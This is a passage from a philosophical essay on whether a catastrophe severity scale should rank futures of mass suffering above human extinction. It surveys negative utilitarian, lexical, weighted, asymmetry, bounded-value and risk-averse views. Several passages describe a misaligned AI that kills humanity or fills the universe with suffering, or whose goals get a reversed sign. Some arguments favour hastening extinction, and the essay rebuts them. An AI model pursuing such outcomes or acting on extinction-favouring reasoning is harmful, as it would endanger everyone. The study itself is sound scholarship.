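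Daniel also warned against concluding that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do just because they are the worst risks in scope and severity. The value of working on a risk also depends on how probable it is, how much anyone can do about it (its tractability) and how few people are already working on it (its neglectedness).

The worse outcome is not always the one to work on first, as some made-up numbers show. Let a flourishing future be worth 1, extinction 0 and a future of mass suffering −1, so that mass suffering is twice as great a loss as extinction. If the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of mass suffering is 1%, halving the chance of extinction gains 0.05 in expected value, and halving the chance of mass suffering gains 0.01. Preventing extinction would then be the better project, unless mass suffering were at least five times easier to prevent.

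S-risks are somewhat less neglected than when Daniel spoke. He knew of only one organisation that explicitly focused on them within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. By 2021, the LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* listed two: the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Daniel had worked under its earlier name, and the Center for Reducing Suffering. Hutchinson thinks longtermists in general have shifted their attention from extinction towards dangers such as extreme concentrations of power. Working on those dangers is not the same as working on mass suffering, though a permanent tyranny could cause it.

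### What "existential risk" lumps together

In their 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor complained that Bostrom's definition of existential risk lumps together events that would create vast suffering and events that would end humanity. For someone who wants to prevent suffering, these can be opposites, since the first fills the future with suffering minds and the second may leave no minds at all. Althaus and Gloor also noted that people often say "existential risk" when they mean extinction, which leaves out the quality of the future. *Varieties of Doom* similarly argues that people use the word "doom" for some AI outcomes that are less bad than death and others that are worse, which makes them seem to agree more than they do about what will happen.

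A table on LessWrong separates the two questions. All four of its examples are existential catastrophes caused by an AI whose goals conflict with human values.

| | Humans go extinct | Humans don't go extinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Vast suffering** | The AI kills everyone and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| **No vast suffering** | The AI kills everyone | The AI keeps humans as pets, limiting their growth without causing immense suffering |

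A pooled top level would give all four outcomes the same rating. The table also shows why it would not be enough to put a single level for "survival with suffering" above one for "extinction". An AI that killed everyone and then ran the alien simulations would belong on the higher level, although humans would be just as extinct as in the box below. An outcome's level has to depend on what happens to every being capable of suffering, including those the AI creates.

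Extinctions can also differ in how they happen. Fırat Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, compares ten scenarios by how much people suffer, whether they consent, whether anyone intended the outcome, whether the decision was legitimate and whether it is reversible. In one scenario, an AI seizes weapons of mass destruction and billions of people die in agony. In another, the last few people choose sterilisation and live out their lives with only mild side effects. Akova argues that such differences can completely change how bad an extinction is. Someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic would see less of a difference, because eight billion painful deaths are a tiny fraction of even 10¹⁶ lost lives. That reply doesn't apply to the simulated aliens, because as many of them could suffer as there are happy people in Bostrom's estimates.

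### Why some suffering risks rank below extinction

Not every suffering risk belongs above extinction, and some may not be existential risks at all. Daniel imagined a universe in which a quarter is full of suffering and three quarters are full of happiness. It would contain far more suffering than Earth ever has. But if a universe full of happiness is worth 1, one full of suffering is worth −1, and extinction is worth 0, this universe is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is much better than extinction. It would be worse than extinction only if suffering counted more than three times as much as happiness.

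Greaves's benchmark gives a similar result. Even compared with a universe full of happiness, the mixed universe loses only half as much value as extinction would, which is well short of her suggested threshold of 90% and doesn't exceed her alternative of 50%. Althaus and Gloor gave a more extreme example, in which 10²⁵ unhappy beings come into existence in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. The happy beings would outnumber the unhappy ones by ten billion to one, but the total suffering would still be astronomical.

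Whether such a future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what "humanity's potential" means. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) describes two views. On one, a civilisation could fulfil its potential and still contain vast suffering, perhaps because some of the computer programs it depends on can suffer. On the other, only a future without severe suffering would fulfil humanity's potential, so every s-risk is also an existential risk. In a passage revised in 2019, Daniel wrote that people with any plausible moral view would value preventing the suffering in the mixed universe, but might disagree about how important that is.

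Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome, which help to show where the boundary lies:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, some fraction of the population at some time suffers so terribly that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some time.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

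Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and suffering with equal weights, might accept an astronomical or net suffering outcome in exchange for greater happiness elsewhere or later. Sotala and Gloor think classical utilitarians would always want to avoid a pan-generational suffering outcome, the only kind that must be worse than extinction on Sotala and Gloor's simple scoring. This scoring is crude because it counts lives without considering how good or bad each one is, so a billion slightly unhappy lives would outweigh 900 million wonderful ones. A working scale would have to compare total happiness with total suffering.

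The term "hyperexistential risk" describes outcomes worse than extinction more exactly than "s-risk" does, because it is defined by comparison with extinction rather than by the amount of suffering, as an s-risk is. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) for a "fate worse than death", meaning any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

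LessWrong suggests that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential. An earlier wording, which the Alignment Forum's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* preserves, said that some are not, because a universe of mildly unhappy experiences would be an s-risk but probably not worse than death. The newer version uses severe suffering as its example, which removes that case but not Daniel's mixed universe, where the suffering is severe and the outcome can still be better than extinction. A hyperexistential risk also need not be an s-risk. If the only survivors of a catastrophe were a million people living in permanent misery, their future would be worse than an empty one, but their suffering might never exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

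A level above extinction should therefore include all outcomes worse than extinction, whether or not they qualify as s-risks. Recent surveys of AI risk have no such level. *The AI Risk Spectrum* divides harms into individual and local risks, catastrophic risks that affect roughly a tenth of humanity or more but allow recovery, and existential risks from which humanity could never recover its full potential. It describes s-risks in an optional note as "a special class of existential risks" that could involve trillions of beings, and contrasts them with extinction, which ends experience altogether. It still ranks them no higher than extinction, because its top level depends on whether humanity can recover, and no outcome is less recoverable than extinction. To rank anything above extinction, the survey would also need to grade how bad the permanent state is.

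### Practical objections

Someone can agree that mass suffering would be worse than extinction and still oppose a level for it. One worry is that the level would make people fixate on remote horrors, because a large enough harm can dominate a calculation however improbable it is. Daniel compared this worry with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should try to avoid hell because it is so bad, even if they think God very probably doesn't exist. But he argued that the wager relies on one arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, with no reason to think one kind of hell more likely than another, whereas concern about s-risks is based on what scientific theories and general knowledge of the world suggest about how the future might go.

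That addresses the objection that s-risks are arbitrary, but the calculation can still be wrong if its probabilities are guesses. Bostrom's calculation about extinction has the same problem. An ordered scale may even help, because it can rank one outcome above another without assigning a number to either.

Another worry is that few people want to spend their time thinking about torment. A contributor to *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* and the discussion around it suggested presenting work on the subject as building the legal and institutional trust that an economy of AI systems will need. The contributor thought a full explanation should follow, to avoid dishonesty, and admitted that the new framing would, if anything, make the work less motivating. A severity scale can't hide what its highest level is for, but it can define that level in dry terms such as total suffering and happiness.

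Another objection is that discussing fates worse than extinction could give bad actors, or a future AI, ideas for threats. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that this danger is small. If someone called an American president and threatened to torture 10⁵⁰ simulated beings, the president would think the caller was crazy. Even a philosopher who cared about those beings could be threatened more easily with harm to family or career. Drug cartels and authoritarian governments already threaten people with torture, so a superintelligent AI wouldn't need to get the idea from people who worry about s-risks. Open discussion could also bring in more people to work on prevention.

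A commenter thought it unclear whether open discussion does more good or harm, and recommended roughly the existing level of caution. Publicity is hard to undo, and if each person decides alone whether something is safe to publish, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. The argument about threats that take less effort may be true of human targets, but an AI that cared about simulated minds as much as about people would be easier to blackmail with threats against those minds.

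Yudkowsky's principle of separation, set out on the reference site Arbital, addresses that danger inside the AI. If a system contains a complete description of what humans value, it also contains what a blackmailer would need to find the most effective threat. An error that reversed the sign of its goals could make it pursue the outcome humans would hate most. Yudkowsky therefore recommends that early systems contain nothing that would identify states worse than death. People labeling training examples for such a system could give death and everything worse the same "bad" label.

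This amounts to a top level that pools extinction with anything worse, and for a good reason. But a reader of the article pointed out that an AI trained in this way would be indifferent if it had to choose between extinction and something worse. Another reader doubted that a system could learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid. People who compare policies need to distinguish extinction from worse outcomes, and a level called "worse than extinction" lets them do so without describing any particular torment.

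The most serious worry is that a higher level would make extinction look acceptable, and that somebody powerful might then end humanity to prevent something worse. But adding a level doesn't make extinction less bad, just as adding a category for stronger hurricanes wouldn't make the existing ones weaker. The possibility of a terrible future also doesn't make extinction better than survival. If survival has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 1 and a 10% chance of one worth −1, its expected value is 0.8, compared with zero for extinction. If happiness and suffering are weighted equally, extinction is preferable only to someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness on average.

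The objection still has some force, because ranking a future below extinction implies that extinction would sometimes be the lesser evil. Akova accepts this. In one scenario, the few survivors of an ecological collapse agree that their future will be grim and choose to die painlessly together. Akova thinks trying to stop them might be wrong. In another, a small group kills everyone, including themselves, with an odourless gas. The deaths are equally painless, but almost nobody has consented and the group has no legitimate authority. A severity scale measures how bad an outcome is and doesn't settle who may bring it about.

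Sotala and Gloor recommend avoiding the choice where possible by seeking measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. Baumann adds that people who prioritise reducing suffering also have reasons to help prevent extinction, because they may be wrong about ethics and because people with different values gain from cooperating. Daniel thought that some work on AI safety and AI policy already reduces both risks. Other measures clearly address one risk more than the other. Disaster shelters would make extinction less likely without improving the survivors' future. An AI that shut itself down after a thousand years would end any suffering it was causing, but would do little to prevent extinction.

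## The case for giving suffering more weight

A future of mass suffering ranks below extinction even if happiness and suffering count equally, but many of the people who worry most about such futures don't weigh the two equally. They hold asymmetric views, on which suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, or on which it is no loss if happy people never exist. Mass suffering still ranks last on these views, but the ranking of extinction changes. On some of these views, extinction is better than a flourishing future.

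### Four asymmetric views

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) sorts such views by how much priority they give to suffering. The strictest form of negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. A slightly milder form lets happiness break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. Philosophers call this rule lexical because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match.

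A lexical view with a threshold holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity. Enough happiness could outweigh any number of headaches, but not torture. A weighted view lets enough happiness outweigh any suffering, but counts suffering more heavily than an equal amount of happiness.

The procreation asymmetry is the view that the misery a person would suffer is a reason not to create them, but the happiness they would enjoy is no reason to create them. It isn't on Ord's list, because it concerns who comes into existence.

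The table compares three futures and leaves out any harm to people alive today. In the flourishing future, nearly everyone is very happy but a few people suffer terribly. The empty future contains nobody who can suffer or be happy. In the last future, every life is miserable.

| View | Flourishing future | Empty future | Mass suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Best | Second | Worst |
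| Negative utilitarianism | Second | Best | Worst |
| Lexical view with a threshold | Second, if anyone's suffering passes the threshold | Best, in that case | Worst |
| Weighted view | Best, if happiness exceeds suffering multiplied by its weight | Second, in that case | Worst |
| Procreation asymmetry | Not better than the empty future, but not clearly worse | Not worse than the flourishing future | Worst |

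### Negative utilitarianism and the world-exploder

Negative utilitarianism goes back to some remarks by the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, but that there is no similar appeal to make a contented person happier. In *Suffering and happiness*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) compares two drugs. One gives an untroubled person intense joy without side effects. The other is an anaesthetic for a patient in surgery. If happiness and suffering were symmetrical, giving the first could be as important as giving the second, but hardly anyone thinks it is. Symmetry would also permit inflicting extreme suffering on one person to make others happier, even if those others were already well off.

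These examples support giving suffering more weight, but they don't show that happiness has none. The joy drug seems less important than the anaesthetic, but not worthless. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) includes a chapter on a bolder idea, that happiness is simply the absence of suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defends a similar claim from his own experience, saying he cannot recall ever feeling anything above neutral. Major accomplishments brought him mainly relief, and he might call a spa visit pleasant only because it involved less discomfort than usual. If nothing is ever better than neutral, a flourishing future has no happiness to offset its suffering. But Knutsson accepts that other people describe their experiences differently, and is unsure what more he could say to them.

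R. N. Smart (1958) raised the best-known objection in *Negative Utilitarianism*. Suppose a ruler controls a weapon that can instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive will certainly suffer before they die, so negative utilitarianism makes using it a duty. Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and considered the act wicked. By the same reasoning, a painless murder benefits the victim. Even a somewhat painful murder would usually benefit the victim, since most people will suffer more from future toothache and illness than they would from being stabbed.

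According to Ord, Popper replied that he had meant the principle as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. He had never meant it as a test of right action.

Smart's example also leaves out animals. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that killing every human would end human suffering without necessarily reducing total suffering. Negative utilitarianism clearly favours the weapon only if it destroys everything that can suffer. So whether this view ranks human extinction above survival depends on which beings remain or appear afterwards, and on how much they suffer.

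Knutsson answers Smart by arguing that traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, has a parallel problem. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings whose total happiness minus suffering was slightly higher. Traditional utilitarianism would call the killing right, even if the replacements suffered more than we do, as long as their extra happiness exceeded their extra suffering. Negative utilitarianism would forbid the killing in that case. Knutsson finds this implication worse than the one Smart raised, because killing to prevent something terrible, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, while killing to create additional happiness is not.

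This is a good reply to anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism in favour of the traditional kind. It doesn't answer people who reject both because they think killing innocent people is wrong whatever the consequences. It also doesn't settle the question that matters for a severity scale, which is whether an empty world that came about without killing would be better than a very good one.

Two of Ord's objections address that question. In the first, a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, could lose almost all its happiness and decline to a life of "muzak and potatoes". The loss doesn't matter under strict negative utilitarianism, though it does under the lexical form. In the second, an inhabitant of the utopia pricks a thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose. The lexical form would require giving up everything good in that world to avoid the pinprick, even though the inhabitant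 thought the rose was worth it.

Knutsson replies to objections of this kind that, in real choices, effort spent on raising happiness could have prevented severe suffering instead, and that happier people tend to suffer less anyway. This may reconcile negative utilitarianism with ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't change how the view ranks outcomes. On a severity scale built on this view, a painless end to all sentient life would be the best possible outcome, and nearly every future in which anyone survives would count as some degree of disaster. This is a serious objection, and those who don't share Knutsson's doubts about happiness have little reason to accept such a scale.

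### Weighted views

Ord wrote that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* responds with Knutsson's list of academics who held the view or something close to it. The quotations on the list cover a broad family of views. J. W. N. Watkins called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist counted themselves as members of the negative utilitarian family because they believed suffering has greater weight than happiness.

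A future with enough happiness still ranks above extinction when suffering gets extra weight, but the weight changes how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a mass-suffering future contains as much suffering as a flourishing future contains happiness. If suffering has ten times the weight of happiness, the mass-suffering future is ten times as far below extinction as the flourishing future is above it. This multiple is the exchange ratio, k. If survival could lead only to these two futures, it would be better than extinction in expectation only if flourishing was more than k times as likely as mass suffering.

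Ord doubts that weights such as "ten times as much" mean anything, because they seem to require a common unit and happiness and suffering have no natural one. In a short video, the Effective Altruism Forum user Benthamite proposes defining units physically. One unit of happiness would be that of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering would be that of the most miserable brain that could be built from the same number. People could then disagree meaningfully about how many units of happiness would make up for one unit of suffering. Nobody can make the measurement, but this practical difficulty doesn't make the weights incoherent.

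Ord's main argument is that acting on weighted views can make everyone worse off. People willingly suffer for greater happiness when they train at a gym or sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to a person's own wellbeing. Everyone's life would improve by 5 units. But if suffering has ten times the moral weight, the exchange scores 10 − 50 = −40, and we would be morally required to prevent it.

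A weighted view can avoid this result by judging whole lives instead of separate experiences. People may then trade suffering for happiness within their own lives, and the extra weight applies only to lives that go badly overall. Critical-level utilitarianism, which Mogensen discusses in his 2023 paper, also judges whole lives, subtracting a fixed amount from each person's lifetime welfare before adding up the results. If the amount is 10, a life worth +50 counts as 40 and a life worth −50 counts as −60, so creating both makes the world worse by 20.

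After the subtraction, a life worth +5 counts as −5, so a vast population of mildly contented people would be worse than an empty world. Mogensen thinks most animals, even those with lives worth living, would fall below a critical level high enough to do what its supporters want. A severity scale based on this view would therefore rank some futures as worse than extinction because their inhabitants were not happy enough, even if none of them was miserable.

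### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

In *The Compensation Question*, the Center for Reducing Suffering asks whether anything can morally outweigh extreme suffering. According to lexical views with a threshold, nothing can. Mogensen (2022) gives the most careful argument for such a view in *The weight of suffering*, though he doesn't endorse the conclusion and wants to find out what we would have to accept to reject it.

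Mogensen ranks populations by the lifetime welfare of their members. A "lousy" life is almost, but not quite, worth living, and a "tortured" life is extremely bad. The argument has two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- For any group of good lives, however many and however good, there is some number of lousy lives that would outweigh them.

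Many people find the first premise plausible because denying it seems repugnant. If it is false, enough lousy lives, each just short of being worth living, could be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, has this implication. The idea behind the second premise is that no lives are so valuable that we should accept unlimited numbers of bad lives for their sake.

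The argument also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better. From these assumptions, Mogensen first shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. If it weren't, one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say a thousand. Two tortured lives would then be at least as good as two thousand lousy ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones, which the first premise rules out.

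Now let X be any existing population, Y any group of good lives, L a lousy life and T a tortured one. By the second premise, some number n of lousy lives outweighs Y. Since one tortured life is worse than those n lousy lives, and ">" means "is better than",

X > X + Y + nL > X + Y + T

Adding a single tortured life therefore makes the world worse, no matter how many wonderful lives come with it.

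Ord's continuity argument applies to this version, but his argument about trade-offs doesn't, because this version ranks whole lives and lets people exchange suffering for happiness within them. The continuity argument uses a series of pains that runs from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh it. Someone who believes in a threshold must say that at some point in the series, a barely noticeable difference in pain makes an infinite difference in badness. Ord also considers placing the break in the number of pinpricks or in the value of happiness, and finds these options no more attractive. A defender could put the break where pain becomes unbearable, but that point may be no sharper than the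 others. The objection applies to Mogensen's first premise as well as to his conclusion, since the premise is already that no number of lousy lives is as bad as ten billion tortured ones.

Supporters of thresholds often appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a whole city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Mogensen thinks readers object because the citizens are wronging the child, not because the child's suffering outweighs the city's happiness. His reaction changes when he imagines a child suffering in a distant country, and a city whose happiness doesn't depend on that suffering but would be lost in the effort to end it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child in Omelas is far from the worst case, and that a threshold could lie at much more severe suffering. As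 a fairer test, it suggests imagining an empty world and asking whether to create the city and the child together.

Mogensen considers the view's implications for extinction its greatest drawback. The view implies that it would be better if nobody new ever came to exist, because the future will almost certainly contain at least one tortured life. Believers in a threshold could set it so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life below it, but Mogensen admits that this might make the view a theoretical curiosity.

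Dropping the assumption that all populations are comparable weakens the conclusion only slightly. It still follows that some number of tortured lives, though perhaps more than one, outweighs any number of good lives. If that number is ten billion and the future holds 10²⁸ people, an estimate Mogensen cites, one tortured life in every 10¹⁸ would be enough to outweigh all the good ones.

Mogensen thinks it is more promising to reject one of the two main premises. One option is to accept that enough lousy lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. The other is to deny that lousy lives can always outweigh good ones, by measuring welfare with two numbers (a, b), where a stands for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and b for lesser pleasures and pains. Outcomes are ranked by total a, and total b only breaks ties. A lousy life has an a of zero, so no number of lousy lives can outweigh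 a life with a positive a. Mogensen applies this to the roughly nine billion chickens that US farms raised for meat in 2007. If those lives are only slightly bad, their number alone wouldn't make the world bad on balance.

On the two-number view, huge numbers of slightly bad lives can't outweigh the value of survival, but mass torture could, because it would presumably push a far below zero. So even on this view, a severity scale could rank some outcomes as worse than extinction.

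### Happy lives that nobody has a reason to create

Under the procreation asymmetry, extinction is bad in a different way from suffering, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything, whereas a miserable person suffers. The philosopher David Benatar explains the difference by claiming that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists who is deprived of it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the asymmetry needn't imply that preventing suffering takes priority over making existing people happier. It treats missing happiness as no loss only when the people who would have enjoyed it never exist.

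On this view, extinction is bad mainly for the people who die. People who are never born lose nothing, so the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is not greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought it was much greater. A severity scale based on this view would place a sudden extinction near other disasters that kill billions, unless humanity's survival mattered for some other reason. If humanity ended because people freely chose to have no more children, the asymmetry would give no reason to call it a catastrophe.

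Some philosophers think the asymmetry even makes extinction desirable. Nils Holtug imagines the last people on Earth deciding whether to have children. A few of their descendants would surely be miserable, and the rest would be happy. Under the asymmetry, the misery is a reason not to have children but the happiness is no reason to have them, so extinction seems better.

Mogensen shows that this doesn't follow. The table gives the lifetime welfare of two people in three outcomes:

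| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B isn't worse than A, because it adds Beom-seok, who has a good life, and adding someone with a good life is neutral. C is better than B, because the same people exist and C has more welfare, equally shared. If C were worse than A, B would be too, so C can't be worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in a loss for Afryea, which is bad, and the addition of Beom-seok, which is neutral. A bad change and a neutral change together therefore don't always make things worse. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can cancel out bad things.

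By a similar argument, adding a mixture of happy and miserable lives doesn't have to make the world worse, so Holtug's conclusion fails. Mogensen finds the same gap in Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. But greedy neutrality can also cancel good things. If we value humanity's survival for its culture or history, adding billions of happy people, though neutral in itself, might cancel that value. People who accept the asymmetry may then have to say that a mostly happy future is neither better nor worse than extinction, which an ordinary scale can't record.

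### Why suffering-focused writers don't seek extinction

Writers who give suffering priority nonetheless reject attempts to end humanity. Baumann gives several reasons, including that they might be wrong about ethics and that people with different values gain from cooperating.

Knutsson argues that people with unusual values have strong practical reasons to compromise, because compromising makes them more likely to achieve their most important goals. He also adapts an argument from theories that treat a person's choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a very large universe, many beings with different values may face similar decisions. Someone who would destroy what others care about should therefore expect more of those others to destroy what he or she cares about. Only this second argument depends on a disputed theory of choice.

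Human extinction might not reduce suffering. More wild animals might live and suffer, with nobody left to help them. Another species capable of space travel might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle the space that humans would have reached, and either might cause more suffering than we would. Knutsson acknowledges that extinction would also stop humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth. But he considers AI an especially poor means of extinction for someone who wants to reduce suffering, because a system that killed everyone might go on to create far more beings that could suffer.

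The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that a lexical view doesn't have to be utilitarian. Someone can believe that happiness never outweighs extreme suffering and also that murdering people, violating their rights and frustrating their wishes are comparably bad. Such a person would object strongly to a violent extinction, even if they saw little wrong with a voluntary one.

Most of these reasons depend on facts about the world or on further values, so they could in principle support the opposite conclusion. For now, they are much better guides to what to do than to how to rank the outcomes, though guidance on what to do may be all a cooperative policy requires. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that nearly all moral views agree on preventing severe suffering but disagree about what is good, so people who are uncertain about ethics have a reason to support preventing it. It also reports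 a competing argument that such people should first keep humanity alive, to give it time to work out what matters. The Center replies that survival preserves this option only if humans keep control and can still coordinate, and that they might lose control to AI or spread across space before they had thought enough.

### Common-sense Infernotopia

Suffering can also outweigh happiness because of how value changes with scale. On some views in *Beyond Existential Risk*, goodness has an upper limit, so value rises ever more slowly as total welfare grows. MacAskill and Assadi think common sense supports a limit, since most of us wouldn't trade a guaranteed world of a hundred billion free and happy people for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

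MacAskill and Assadi base their case that badness has no matching limit on Common-sense Infernotopia, a future hell in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Suppose the only alternative to this future is to use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology should be used only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this plausible, though the paper's formula attaches the 10% to the painless ending, apparently by mistake. They also think any hell can be made twice as bad by making it much bigger.

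Putting the two judgments together produces a startling result. About 10²² star systems are within humanity's reach. Set extinction at 0 and the upper limit of goodness at 1, and suppose that filling one star system with suffering scores −1. Filling all of them would then score −10²². If q is the chance of that outcome, and every other future is as good as possible, the expected value of survival is

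(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10²²

Because the exchange ratio k is 10²², this is negative if q, the chance of the worst future, is greater than about 1 in 10²², even when an excellent future is nearly certain. Even if a star system full of suffering were only a thousandth as bad as the best future is good, the break-even chance would be 1 in 10¹⁹. Nobody could justify enough confidence about the far future to put q below that.

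MacAskill and Assadi treat the result as an objection to the bounded view, at least as a defence of maxipok. Someone who held that view might conclude that promoting human extinction was one of the best things to do, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends. A pessimist could accept the same reasoning and treat it as a reason against survival.

The argument is stronger as a criticism of the bounded view. An upper limit is attractive partly because it stops tiny chances of enormous goods from dominating every decision, but without a lower limit, tiny chances of enormous harms dominate instead. Anyone who adopted the upper limit for this reason should be equally suspicious of a conclusion that depends on a 1 in 10²² chance.

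Each way to avoid this problem has a drawback. A lower limit of −1,000 would raise the break-even chance to about 0.1%, but would imply that, beyond a certain point, torturing more beings hardly makes things worse. Ignoring very small probabilities would preserve the case for survival, but someone would have to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore. Removing the upper limit would allow the best futures to be as far above extinction as the worst are below it, but would also let tiny chances of the best futures dominate the comparison.

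On a bounded view, the value of what humans add depends on how much welfare exists elsewhere, including in any alien civilisations. MacAskill and Assadi regard this as absurd. If there is already a great deal of welfare elsewhere, humanity can make only a small difference to the total, and the curve relating welfare to value is nearly straight over small differences. Someone with a bounded view would then act much like someone without one, though they would still care much more about losses than gains.

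A milder version of the argument is harder to dismiss. If k is a million, survival has negative expected value once the chance of the worst future exceeds about one in a million. That chance is small but not absurdly small, and people who cap goodness near the level of common-sense utopia need some reason to think k is lower.

### Risk aversion

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion without giving suffering any extra value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022), a donor can leave things as they are, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

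Pettigrew counts only human pleasure and pain, and assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. The long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time.

| Future | Score | Chance if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
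| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Each donation changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, a donation to the Happy Future Fund raises expected value by about a billion units, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by about the same amount.

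Pettigrew objects that we needn't maximise expected value. Most people think it reasonable to prefer 30 units of something for certain to a 50% chance of 100, although the gamble is worth 50 on average. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits such preferences by giving more weight to worse outcomes. A simple version takes the chance of an outcome at least as good as a given one and raises it to a power such as 1.5. With Pettigrew's numbers, the weight of the long happy future then falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while that of the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one. Doing nothing scores about −10¹² instead of 10¹⁴, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation becomes the best choice.

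Risk aversion doesn't change any of the scores in the table, so this isn't an argument about severity. Two people could agree on how bad every outcome is and still disagree about which risks to take. Risk aversion would have less effect if the long happy future were much more likely or the miserable one much less likely.

Pettigrew offers two reasons why morality might require risk aversion. Perhaps people should apply their own attitudes to risk when making moral choices, or perhaps they should combine the attitudes of everyone their choice affects, most of whom dislike risk. Mogensen explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks we should be highly risk-avoidant by default, especially in decisions that mainly affect future people. In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as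 a case for hastening extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute the duty to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. In Pettigrew's example, a lead hiker must decide whether to keep climbing in bad weather for the view, and cannot consult the rest of the group. Most of us think the leader should turn back, and Pettigrew's explanation is that some of the group may be averse to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler explanation is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. Their explanation also permits giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, which we might have to avoid if we always deferred to the more cautious attitude.

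Deferring to future people raises a further problem, because our choices affect who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child now or later. The earlier child would face an even chance of great happiness or great unhappiness, and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfied life, and would grow up to love risk. Either choice turns out to be wrong by the resulting child's attitude to risk, since the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble.

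In their last reply, they accept the risk aversion but deny that it justifies hastening extinction. A donor who fears a long miserable future can work against permanent tyranny, war or factory farming instead. If two interventions reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, the one that makes a happy or middling future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. Trying to end humanity could also make a miserable future more likely. Even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement accepts that voluntary extinction would require everyone to comply, with no accidental pregnancies. Other methods, such as nuclear or biological war, could leave survivors in the kind of future the donor wanted to prevent.

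## Whether one scale can hold both extinction and mass suffering

Moral views differ on where extinction belongs on a severity scale. The scale's designers could adopt one of these views, or they could leave each user to decide whether extinction or mass suffering is worse.

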